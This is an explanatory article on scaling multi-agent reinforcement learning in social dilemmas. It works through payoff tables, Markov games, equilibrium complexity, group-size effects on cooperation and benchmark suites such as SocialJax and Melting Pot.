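# Scaling multi-agent reinforcement learning to more complex games and larger populations

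## Social dilemmas, learning agents and the three ways to scale up

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is the branch of machine learning that studies several agents learning by trial and error in a shared environment, each from a reward signal. The standard textbook, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), lists warehouse robots, board and video games, autonomous driving and electronic trading as applications. Part of the field studies when agents that each pursue their own reward end up cooperating and when they end up fighting, a question that comes from game theory. Early experiments had two players and a payoff table. Scaling up means testing whether the results still hold, and whether the training methods still work, in games with space, time and hidden information and in groups of ten, a hundred or a thousand agents.

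### The prisoner's dilemma

In a matrix game, each player picks one action and a table gives the payoffs. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses the following version, in which the first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
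| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

The four payoffs have conventional letters: R for the reward for mutual cooperation (here −1), P for the punishment for mutual defection (−2), T for the temptation to defect against a cooperator (0) and S for the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector (−3).

Suppose the other player cooperates with probability q. The average payoff is then −q − 3(1 − q) = 2q − 3 for cooperating and −2(1 − q) = 2q − 2 for defecting, so defecting is better by exactly 1 whatever q is. An agent that cooperates with probability p gets 2q − 2 − p on average, so a learner that keeps adjusting p to raise its payoff ends at p = 0. The same is true of the other agent, so both get −2 when both could have had −1. This makes the game a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate.

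Repeating the game changes the incentives, because a player can now react to the other's earlier moves. A player using tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. With a discount factor of 0.96, each round counts 0.96 times as much as the one before. Against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation then earns −1/0.04 = −25 in total, while constant defection earns 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, for a total of −48. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. Constant mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium.

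A learner meets tit-for-tat only if its partner has already learned it. Early in training, both agents react more or less at random, so cooperating now does little to bring about cooperation later, while defecting still earns an extra point at once. Both drift towards defection. Once they are there, a single cooperative move loses a point, and a partner that always defects never makes up for it. Foerster and colleagues measured the outcome over 50 training runs. Each agent's behaviour was defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Agents that only improved their own expected return ended at −1.98 per round, almost exactly the payoff of permanent mutual defection. Agents that also took into account how their behaviour would alter the partner's next learning step (an early form of opponent shaping)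 ended at −1.06, so the game allowed a good outcome that ordinary learning mostly missed. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) likewise describes the cooperative equilibria as notoriously hard to reach when self-interested agents maximise their own reward.

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that Q-learning, a common algorithm, can sometimes escape mutual defection. A Q-learning agent stores an estimate, the Q-value, of the long-term reward from each action in each situation, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. In the paper, the agent learns by self-play, meaning it plays a copy of itself, and its estimates start too high. Agents that begin by always defecting get less reward than they estimated, so the estimate for defecting after mutual defection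 falls until cooperating looks better, and they try it. A little later, the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls in the same way. The agents settle on win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise.

The result depends on the payoffs, because win-stay, lose-shift can sustain itself only if the discount factor exceeds (T − R)/(R − P). For a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3 and P = 1, that bound is one half, which is easy to exceed. For the table above it is 1, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Two experiments on "the iterated prisoner's dilemma" may therefore differ in whether win-stay, lose-shift can sustain cooperation.

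### Agents, policies and Markov games

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. It learns a policy, the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. A policy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma can be five numbers, while one for a video game is usually a neural network with thousands or millions of parameters.

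Richer games need a richer description than a table. A Markov game is a game played over many steps, in which the joint action changes a shared state and pays each agent a reward. Formally, a Markov game for n agents consists of

- a set of states $S$;
- for each agent $i$, a set of actions $A_i$ and an observation function $O_i$, which gives the part of state $s$ that the agent perceives;
- a transition function $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agents take these actions in state $s$;
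- for each agent $i$, a reward function $r_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

Each agent tries to find a policy $\pi_i$ that makes its expected discounted reward as large as possible:

$$V_i(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r_i(s_t, a_{1,t}, \dots, a_{n,t})\right]$$

The expectation depends on every agent's policy. A matrix game is the special case with a single state that every player sees. When $O_i$ hides part of the state, such as everything more than a few squares away, the game is partially observable, and an agent may need memory to act well.

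The simplest way to train agents in such a game is to run an ordinary single-agent algorithm for each one. Each agent is then an independent learner, which learns from its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Most single-agent algorithms assume a fixed environment, but this one keeps changing because the other agents are learning too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls independent learning a surprisingly strong baseline, especially where agents have symmetric roles and share one network.

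Centralised training is the main alternative. The learning algorithm sees all agents' information while they train, but each agent later acts on its own. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes centralised information as anything an agent will lack when it acts, such as the other agents' policies or a joint estimate of how well the group is doing. Some methods also keep central control during play, but the number of joint actions and observations then grows exponentially with the number of agents, as *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) points out.

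Common reward is a separate choice from centralised training. It gives every agent the same reward, usually the group's total. In the table above, the totals are −2 if both agents cooperate, −3 if one does and −4 if neither does, so an agent rewarded with the total gains a point from cooperating whatever its partner does. This removes the dilemma, though the agents may still find it hard to coordinate or to work out whose action earned the reward. Much of the research on centralised training deals with common-reward games, and success in them is weak evidence about agents whose interests conflict.

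### From the payoff table to Gathering and Wolfpack

In 2017, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind moved the study of social dilemmas from matrix games to Markov games in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They objected that a payoff table treats cooperation as a single act, whereas people outside the laboratory cooperate through many actions over time, to varying degrees, and while partly aware of what the other side has begun to do. They therefore defined cooperation and defection as properties of whole policies.

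The definition of a sequential social dilemma starts from four conditions on a matrix game. Mutual cooperation must beat mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S) and taking turns at exploiting each other (2R > T + S). There must also be a motive to defect, which can be greed, where exploiting a cooperator beats mutual cooperation (T > R), fear, where mutual defection beats being exploited (P > S), or both. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, Chicken has only greed, and Stag Hunt, in which a player is safe alone but does best with a reliable partner, has only fear. A Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if it has a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting policies whose average payoffs, when played against each other, satisfy the same conditions.

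Leibo and colleagues built two such games, each played by two learning agents on a grid. In Gathering, the players collect apples worth 1 point each, and an apple grows back after a set delay. A player can also fire a beam, which removes the rival for a set time after two hits. Firing earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are near.

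The agents were independent learners, each with its own deep Q-network, a small neural network that replaces the table of Q-values. Each agent saw only a window of the grid around it and chose among eight actions, in episodes of 1,000 steps. In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues varied how fast apples grew back and how long a hit player stayed out, and after 40 million training steps they counted how often the agents fired. The agents became aggressive when apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for long, and mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, a larger bonus for joint captures and a wider radius led the wolves to hunt in pairs more often. Some wolves met first and then went after the prey together, while others found the prey and waited for a partner.

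To recover a payoff table, the researchers treated policies trained under peaceful conditions as cooperators and policies trained under harsh conditions as defectors, matched them in all combinations and averaged the scores. Most of the Gathering settings that met the four conditions turned out to be prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack yielded prisoner's dilemmas, Chicken and Stag Hunt, depending on the settings. These tables need careful reading because they give the payoffs for choosing between two ready-made policies, a choice that no agent in the experiment faced.

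When Leibo and colleagues enlarged the agents' networks, defection rose in Gathering and fell in Wolfpack. They attribute this to the harder behaviour needing the larger network. Defection is harder in Gathering, because hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, while cooperation is harder in Wolfpack, because hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. Two games that both reduce to a prisoner's dilemma can therefore respond in opposite directions to the same change in the agents, and an experimenter could not predict this from the payoffs alone.

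The effect of patience also differs between games. In the repeated matrix game, agents must care about the future to cooperate, so Foerster and colleagues set a high discount factor. In both of Leibo's games, however, agents that gave more weight to the future defected more. In Gathering, this is likely because removing a rival takes effort now and brings apples later.

Gathering and Wolfpack are no longer a test of current methods, but their format, the sequential social dilemma, is still in use. Later games such as Clean Up and Commons Harvest have larger groups share a resource, and *OpenSocialJax* (October 2026) is a new benchmark made up of these dilemmas.

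### Three ways to scale up

An experiment with two learners and a payoff table can be scaled up in three ways. The game can become more complex, with more steps, more actions and less information for each agent. The group can become larger. The co-players can also become more varied, so that an agent meets partners with different strategies instead of one training partner or copies of itself. Papers use "scalable" for all three, but progress in one does not necessarily bring progress in another.

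Opponent shaping has worked in more complex games, but its benefits have not consistently carried over to larger groups. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) introduced Shaper, a method that extended the idea from short matrix games to long games in which cooperating takes a sequence of actions. *Leading the Pack* (2023) then tested the same method with more players. In a prisoner's dilemma with several players, the group's total payoff was highest when about a third of them used Shaper, and fell when more did. In Stag Hunt and a game about a shared commons, where a majority has to cooperate, adding shapers did not help.

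Studies with large groups of agents often don't involve a social dilemma. *SCoUT* (2026), a method for communication within large teams, trained agents in a grid battle with up to 100 fighters on each side, where earlier work on structured communication had typically stopped at 64. The conflict in that game is between the teams, so agents only need to coordinate with their own side. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026), which appeared within about two months of *SCoUT*, gives agents a reason to overuse a shared resource. Its scalability test had four agents and three apple trees on a 16 by 16 grid, and a tree was lost permanently once its apples were gone. *SCoUT*'s result with 200 fighters therefore doesn't show that learning agents can cooperate at that scale in a social dilemma.

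Training with varied co-players can lead agents to cooperate rather than defect, even in a very simple game. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random, and had to infer from play which it was facing. These agents learned to cooperate. Agents that trained only against another learner ended up in mutual defection, as did agents that were told their partner's identity at the start, which suggests that cooperation depends on having to infer who the partner is. Weis and colleagues call the approach a scalable path to cooperation, but their experiment had only two players, two actions and a payoff table, so whether it works in a richer game or a larger group is still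 an open question.

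## What gets harder as the game and the group grow

A larger experiment can fail because of computation or incentives. The agents may be unable to find good behaviour because there are too many combinations to try or because everything around them keeps changing. They may also find the behaviour that rewards each of them most, and that behaviour may be defection. More training can solve the computational problem but not the incentive problem, which it may even make worse, since agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering. The two problems are therefore worth estimating separately before running the experiment.

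Suppose an experimenter enlarges a game like Gathering from two agents to seven. Each agent has eight actions, the grid is 16 by 16 squares, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps.

### Counting joint actions, states and histories

Two agents with eight actions each have 64 joint actions, and seven such agents have $8^7 = 2{,}097{,}152$. For agents with five actions each, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives 9,765,625 joint actions for ten agents and about 95 trillion for twenty.

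How much this matters depends on the training method. With seven agents and eight actions each, a central learner that stores a value for every joint action needs 2,097,152 entries per state, while independent learners need eight each, or 56 in all. According to the survey of training methods in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025), centralised training coordinates small and medium-sized groups well but becomes computationally demanding in large ones. The computation for independent learning grows only in proportion to the number of agents, but they coordinate less well. Mean-field methods avoid the growth in joint actions by replacing the other agents with a summary of their behaviour, which introduces an approximation error.

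The number of possible states also grows quickly with the number of agents. If each agent can stand on any of 256 squares and agents can share squares, seven agents have $256^7$ possible arrangements, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, ignoring the apples. That is too many to store in a table. Neural networks avoid the need for a table by treating similar states alike, but guarantees proved for tables then no longer apply.

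Hidden information adds a third kind of growth, in the number of histories of actions and observations that an agent may have to tell apart. With two actions and two observations, there are 1,024 histories after five steps and 1,048,576 after ten. A deterministic policy picks one action for each history. A three-step game allows $2^{21}$ such policies per agent, as many as the joint actions of the seven agents above. For a ten-step game, the number of policies has more than 105,000 digits. Making a partially observable game a little longer can therefore enlarge the search more than adding several agents.

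### Moving targets and noisy rewards

Garrido-Merchán lists three problems for independent learners when all agents learn at once. The best policy shifts while the agent is still looking for it. Many algorithms also reuse stored experience, which was collected with partners who have since changed. Finally, the agent's value estimates average over partner behaviour from different periods, so they are not correct for any actual game. A central critic, which estimates value from every agent's action during training, helps only with the last problem.

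A levelled-off reward curve, the usual sign of success, is unreliable in multi-agent learning. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two learners in a zero-sum game moved steadily away from the equilibrium for 2,000 steps while their average reward stayed at zero.

As Garrido-Merchán recounts, Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no simple learning rule of a certain kind converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game. The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that have no memory and in which an agent doesn't use the other agents' payoffs. Some rules with a short memory and some randomness avoid this limit, so the theorem doesn't make convergence impossible in general.

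A common reward brings a different difficulty, because each agent's effect is harder to detect when more agents contribute to the total. Suppose an agent's choice changes the group's total by 1 point, and each other agent adds an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 2. Three other agents then produce noise with a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{3} \approx 3.5$, and 99 others produce $2\sqrt{99} \approx 19.9$. The number of episodes needed to detect the agent's effect grows with the square of the noise, so it is 33 times as high in a group of 100 as in a group of four. It is even higher if the other agents' contributions rise and fall together.

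### Why equilibria are hard to compute

Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomise, but finding one can take impractically long. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Finding a Nash equilibrium in two-player matrix games with arbitrary payoffs is PPAD-complete, which means it is one of the hardest problems in the class PPAD. Problems in this class always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient algorithm that solves all of them. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception, because linear programming solves them efficiently.

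Equilibria are at least as hard to find in Markov games as in matrix games, which are a special case. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) shows that finding an approximate equilibrium in which each agent's choice depends only on the current state is PPAD-complete, as it is for matrix games.

A weaker target, the coarse correlated equilibrium, is easier to compute in matrix games, where linear programming finds one efficiently from the payoff table. In this equilibrium, a shared random signal determines each agent's action, and no agent can gain by deciding beforehand to ignore the signal and follow its own policy. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that this advantage disappears in Markov games if the policy must be stationary, meaning that it treats a given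 state the same way at every time step. The problem is then PPAD-hard (at least as hard as every problem in PPAD), even with two players who take turns, a fixed discount factor and a fixed margin of error. The proof is complete for policies that must be in equilibrium from every state, but it relies on an unproven conjecture for those that must be in equilibrium only from the start of the game. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) extends the hardness result to two-player games in which each player has two actions and only one player controls the state changes.

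Planning can also be hard when agents share the same reward. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) studies such agents when each sees only part of the state. It assumes a known model and a fixed number of steps, smaller than the number of states. Even with only two agents, deciding whether any joint policy reaches a given reward is then complete for NEXP, a much harder class than PPAD. The problem therefore provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. If the agents' observations together reveal the whole state, the proof needs three agents, although Garrido-Merchán lists the two-agent case as hard too.

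The proof also shows why the problem is hard. Two agents each see one position on a large board and name a tile for it. They avoid a penalty only if their two tiles could belong to the same valid pattern. Since neither knows which position the other saw, both policies must contain the same complete valid pattern, and finding one is extremely hard.

The problem becomes easier when the agents affect each other less. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that if the agents' observations together reveal the state, and no agent's actions affect what happens to another agent or what it sees, the problem is NP-complete, which is a lower complexity class but still a hard one. Gathering would not meet these conditions even with a common reward, because when one agent eats an apple, the other can't.

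These are all worst-case results, so a particular game may still be easy. They also apply from two or three agents upwards, so they don't measure how much harder a game with 40 agents is than one with four. According to Garrido-Merchán, the added difficulty nearly always comes from the size of the problem, above all the number of joint actions.

### What V-learning avoids

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) keeps the growing number of joint actions from increasing the amount of training needed. Each agent runs the algorithm on its own. For every state and time step, it stores one estimate of future reward, whereas Q-learning over joint actions would store one for every combination of actions. The agent chooses its actions with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks among a few options whose payoffs may change arbitrarily. Such algorithms guarantee that, in the long run, the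 agent does almost as well as if it had always played the best single action, whatever the others did. When every agent has this guarantee at every state and step, their combined play over training approximates a coarse correlated equilibrium.

Let $H$ be the number of steps in an episode, $S$ the number of states, $A_i$ the number of actions of agent $i$, $A$ the largest of these numbers and $\epsilon$ the error allowed. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, V-learning needs

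$$\frac{H^5 S A}{\epsilon^2} \text{ episodes, where earlier methods needed } \frac{H^4 S^2 \prod_i A_i}{\epsilon^2}.$$

With seven agents and eight actions each, the action term falls from 2,097,152 to 8. It falls only to 64 for a correlated equilibrium, a stricter target in which no agent can gain by disobeying its instruction, even after seeing it.

The theorem assumes finite numbers of states and actions, episodes of fixed length and agents that all see the full state. To follow the resulting policy, the agents repeatedly pick a moment from their training history and act as they did then. They need a shared random seed so that they all pick the same moment. The policy therefore depends on the history of play, so the result doesn't contradict the hardness of stationary equilibria. Daskalakis and colleagues give another algorithm whose policies depend only on the state and the time step.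 It also uses shared randomness and still needs only polynomial time and data.

V-learning removes the product of the action sets, but the number of states still multiplies as agents are added. With $H = 1{,}000$ and about 7 × 10¹⁶ arrangements of agents, the formula gives more than 10³² episodes, even for an allowed error of a full point. The formula is useful for showing how the required number of episodes grows, but not for estimating how long a real experiment will take.

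Reaching a coarse correlated equilibrium also does not ensure cooperation. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection, because an agent that the signal ever assigned to cooperate would gain by committing to defect.

### Group size and the incentive to contribute

The public goods game is the standard model of a social dilemma with many players. Each of $N$ agents has one unit and either keeps it or gives it to a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by $r$ and splits it equally among all agents, including those who gave nothing. If $c_i$ is 1 when agent $i$ gives and 0 when it doesn't, its payoff is

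$$1 - c_i + \frac{r}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j$$

Each unit a player gives returns $r$ to the group, split equally among its $N$ players, so the giver loses $1 - r/N$ whatever the others do. The game is a social dilemma when $r$ lies between 1 and $N$. Enlarging the group from 4 to 40 cuts the giver's return per unit to a tenth if $r$ stays fixed, but leaves it unchanged if $r/N$ stays fixed.

| | N = 4, r = 2 | N = 40, r = 2 | N = 40, r = 20 |
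|---|---|---|---|
| **Return to the giver (r/N)** | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| **Net cost of giving** | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| **Payoff to each if nobody gives** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Payoff to each if all give** | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| **Payoff to a lone defector** | 2.5 | 2.95 | 20.5 |
| **Fewest givers who do better than if nobody gave** | 3 | 21 | 3 |

Group size alone doesn't determine how strong the incentive to defect is. With $r$ fixed, the larger group has a harder dilemma. A player loses almost twice as much by giving, and more than half the group must give for the givers to gain overall. With $r/N$ fixed, a player loses the same amount by giving as in the smaller group, full cooperation is worth ten times as much, and the givers gain overall if just three of the 40 players give.

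In richer games, adding agents can reduce what each one gets from a shared resource or leave it unchanged, depending on the resource. If more agents share the same number of apples, each gets a smaller share of any it preserves. Information can be shared with another agent without leaving less for the others. An experimenter who adds agents to a grid without adding apples has therefore changed the incentives as well as the group size.

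Learning gets slower as the group grows, even when $r/N$ stays fixed. Suppose every other agent gives half the time, at random. Their choices then give an agent's payoff a standard deviation of about 0.43 in the group of four and 1.56 in the group of 40 with $r = 20$. Giving lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.5 in both groups, but an agent in the larger group needs 13 times as many rounds to detect that loss. If an experiment stops early, the larger group may look more cooperative only because its members haven't yet learned that defecting earns more.

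### Reciprocity in a large group

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat works because the punishment falls on the player who defected. Withholding from a common pot hurts every other agent too. If one of 40 agents keeps its unit, another might withhold its own in response. With $r = 2$, that response takes 0.05 from the defector and from each of the 38 bystanders. The punisher saves 0.95, as a defector would, so the others can't easily tell punishment from another defection.

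The group can threaten more, for instance by having everyone stop giving for good as soon as anyone fails to give. This deters a patient agent if the discount factor is at least

$$\frac{1 - r/N}{r - r/N}$$

which is 0.33 for the group of four, 0.49 for 40 agents with $r = 2$ and 0.03 for 40 agents with $r = 20$. All three are easy to meet, so cooperation can be an equilibrium even in a large group.

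But such a threat breaks down when agents make mistakes, and learning agents make them constantly because they try out actions at random. If each agent accidentally fails to give 1% of the time, the first accident comes after about 25 rounds on average in a group of four, but after only about three in a group of 40. If the group tolerates a few failures, a few agents can defect on purpose without consequence. This is less of a problem in games where agents can see who defected and respond to that agent alone, as they can with Gathering's beam.

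### Why convergence does not mean cooperation

Repeated games usually have many equilibria. Roughly, according to the folk theorem of game theory, almost any pattern of average payoffs can be an equilibrium if players are patient enough and each gets more than it could secure by itself.

In the public goods game, the number of equilibria grows quickly with the number of agents. Suppose a fixed set of agents gives every round, the rest never give, and all giving ends if a member of the set stops. With a discount factor of 0.96, this is an equilibrium whenever the set is large enough for its members to do better than if nobody gave. With $r = 2$, four agents have five such sets, and forty agents have about 481 billion. The sets for forty agents range from 21 givers, with 19 free riders, to the whole group. It is also an equilibrium for nobody ever to give.

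If learning settles at all, it settles in an equilibrium, but nothing ensures that the equilibrium is a good one. Garrido-Merchán analyzes a Stag Hunt with one equilibrium worth 4 to each player and a safer one worth 3. Under a standard model of noisy learning, the players end up in the safer equilibrium with probability 0.99995 as the noise becomes very small. More data, larger networks or longer training would not change this, because it follows from the learning rule. Researchers who report that agents have converged therefore also need to report how the agents' total reward compares with the totals under full cooperation and full defection.

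### Telling the two problems apart

Training the same agents in the same game twice, once with individual rewards and once with a common reward, can help show why they fail. If they succeed only with the common reward, the incentives are probably the cause. If they fail both times, they probably can't solve the task, although in a large group the noise in the common reward could also be the cause.

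*s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) compared common and individual rewards in teams of small language models. Each of four agents held a private number, and the team succeeded if any agent submitted the full sorted list. With a common reward, teams succeeded 93% of the time. When each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list, success fell to 13%. Sending a number then helped only the other agents, so the agents learned to wait for messages, and many never sent one.

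The same policies did badly in teams of 16, even with the common reward, so a conflict of interest can't explain that failure. If each message is received and recorded correctly with probability $q$, the chance that at least one agent collects all the numbers is at most $Nq^{N-1}$. With $q = 0.7$, that limit is above 1 for four agents, so it doesn't constrain them, but it is under 8% for sixteen. The policies had also trained only in teams of four, and Jha and colleagues ran each training condition once, so training in larger teams might give a better result.

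In the other task, the agents searched a maze for an exit, and the whole team succeeded if any one of them found it. Individual rewards worked about as well as a common one. Larger teams did better, as expected from simple probability. If each agent independently finds the exit 30% of the time, a team of four succeeds 76% of the time and a team of sixteen almost always does.

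## Choosing a richer game, checking its incentives and running it fast enough

Researchers usually take a richer social dilemma from an existing suite of games. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind suite of more than 50 games and a protocol for testing agents among unfamiliar partners. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents nine games, most of them adapted from Melting Pot, that run on graphics processors (GPUs). It also measures the incentives in each game.

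### Six games and what they test

In SocialJax, every agent sees a window of 11 by 11 squares. Most Melting Pot games use the same size, with nine rows ahead of the agent, one behind it and five columns to either side. Melting Pot agents receive this window as an image, while SocialJax agents receive a number representing the contents of each square.

Coins has two agents and coins in two colours, one for each agent. Collecting any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. An agent cooperates by leaving its partner's coins alone. Coins is one of the easier games because the harm is immediate and only one agent can have caused it.

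Clean Up tests whether agents will work for a public good. Seven agents earn 1 point for each apple they pick in an orchard, but apples grow only if a nearby river is clean enough. In SocialJax, the river stays clean for 50 steps, then another tile becomes polluted with probability 0.5 at each step. An agent can clean only tiles close in front of it, so it has to leave the orchard to clean the river, while the agents that stay can pick the apples.

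In Commons Harvest, which tests restraint, seven agents pick apples worth 1 point each. The probability that a picked apple grows back on each step depends on how many apples remain within two squares: 0.025 with three or more, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one and zero with none. The average wait therefore rises from 40 steps to 200 and then to 1,000 as the apples run down, and once none are left, nothing grows back. A lone agent has no reason to take the last apple in a patch until the episode is nearly over, but in a group, an agent that leaves it may lose it to another agent. The Open version has no inner walls. In the Closed version, the apples are in two rooms with one entrance each, so one agent with a beam can keep the others out. The Partnership version has two entrances per room, so guarding one room takes two agents.

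In Coop Mining, six agents choose between a safe reward and a larger joint one. Iron ore gives 1 point to an agent working alone. Gold ore gives 8 points to each miner, but only if another agent joins within three steps. Melting Pot requires exactly two miners for gold, while SocialJax allows two to four.

Gift Refinement tests trust among five agents. An agent that finds a token can consume it for 1 point or give it away, in which case the receiver gets three tokens. Tokens can triple twice, so one can become nine. If agent A gives its only token to B, B can keep all three it receives or give one back, which would leave A with three and B with two.

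Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena places a payoff table inside a grid world. Agents collect green tokens, which stand for cooperating, and red tokens, which stand for defecting. When one agent hits another with a beam, both get a payoff based on the mix of tokens each holds, with R = 3, S = −1, T = 5 and P = 1. Suppose an agent with three green tokens and one red meets an agent with only green. The first gets ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 5 = 3.5 points, and the second gets ¾ × 3 − ¼ × 1 = 2. Agents can therefore cooperate to different degrees, and they can also try to choose whom they meet.

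Versions of the same game can differ in size and difficulty. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, the main experiment uses a version of Commons Harvest with two agents and 16 apples on an 8 by 8 grid, and the agents can see the whole grid. Success in this version is weak evidence that a method will work in the seven-agent version, where agents have a limited view.

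### Payoff conditions for a larger group

The two-player conditions use the four payoffs R, P, S and T. For a group of $N$ agents, let $C(x)$ be the average return of a cooperator and $D(x)$ that of a defector when $x$ of the agent's $N-1$ co-players cooperate. The game is a sequential social dilemma if

- $C(N-1) > D(0)$, so that everyone cooperating is better than everyone defecting;
- $C(N-1) > C(0)$, so that a cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors;
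- $D(x) > C(x)$ when few co-players cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both.

With two agents, $C(1)$, $C(0)$, $D(1)$ and $D(0)$ are R, S, T and P. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) measures greed as T − R and fear as P − S, and the gap $D(x) - C(x)$ extends both measures to larger groups.

A Schelling diagram plots $C(x)$ and $D(x)$ against $x$. The rows below use the public goods game with four agents to show how to read one. The multiplier $r$ is 2 in the first two rows and 6 in the last two.

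| Co-players who give | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff for giving, r = 2** | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| **Payoff for keeping, r = 2** | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| **Payoff for giving, r = 6** | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| **Payoff for keeping, r = 6** | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 5.5 |

With $r = 2$, keeping earns 0.5 more than giving in every column, so the game has both fear and greed. With $r = 6$, giving earns 0.5 more in every column, so there is no dilemma. Comparing members of the same group can wrongly suggest a temptation to defect, because the payoffs of givers and keepers come from different columns. For example, if two of the four agents give when $r = 6$, the givers get 3 points each and the keepers get 4, but each keeper has two giving co-players and each giver has only one.

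The diagram also shows how many agents must cooperate before they do better than if everyone defected. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) calls this number the minimum viable coalition size and notes that a dilemma is generally harder to resolve when the number is larger.

### Building a Schelling diagram from trained agents

Without a payoff table, an experimenter has to measure the payoffs with trained policies, which Guo and colleagues did roughly as follows.

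1. Train one set of agents with a common reward to serve as cooperators, and another with individual rewards to serve as defectors.
2. Stop all learning and form groups with every possible number of cooperators. With seven agents, this makes eight kinds of group.
3. Let the groups play, and average the returns of cooperators and defectors separately. Guo and colleagues used 30 episodes.
4. Take $C(x)$ from the groups with $x + 1$ cooperators and $D(x)$ from the groups with $x$ cooperators.
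5. Compare the two curves at each $x$, and plot the average return of the whole group as well.

The group-average line is useful because the conditions for larger groups, unlike those for two players, don't require full cooperation to be best for the group. In Melting Pot's Clean Up, for example, apples grow fastest with two agents cleaning, so a third adds nothing.

Training agents on a common reward doesn't guarantee that they cooperate, so the behaviour of the supposed cooperators is worth checking. Leibo and colleagues classified policies by behaviour rather than by training reward, using a threshold on a continuous measure. They noted that some policies may then count as neither cooperating nor defecting.

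If agents have different abilities or roles, average payoffs can hide the fact that one of them has no reason to defect. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) therefore requires the payoff conditions to hold for each agent separately. Changing the game's settings can also change the incentives. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) uses a multi-agent stag hunt in which an agent that hunts stag is normally rewarded if at least one other agent joins in. In one setting, though, a hunter risked getting nothing once there were more than two hunters. An experimenter who changes the group size or the resources should therefore redraw the diagram.

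### What the measurements found

The table shows the motives that Guo and colleagues found, along with the returns of agents trained with individual and common rewards. All the agents used independent PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts a policy in small steps.

| Game | Agents | Return, individual rewards | Return, common reward | Main motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coins** | 2 | 39 | 164 | Fear |
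| **Commons Harvest: Open** | 7 | 67 | 420 | Fear |
| **Commons Harvest: Closed** | 7 | 71 | 338 | Fear |
| **Commons Harvest: Partnership** | 7 | 69 | 342 | Fear |
| **Clean Up** | 7 | 0 | 970 | Greed |
| **Coop Mining** | 6 | 446 | 726 | Greed |
| **Gift Refinement** | 5 | 105 | 505 | Fear |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena** | 4 or 5 | 144 | 227 | Greed |

(Guo and colleagues give both four and five as the group size for the last game.)

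Agents did better with a common reward in every game, so they were able to learn the task, and the incentives explain much of the failure. In Clean Up, agents that shared only part of their rewards did even better, so the common-reward result is not an upper limit.

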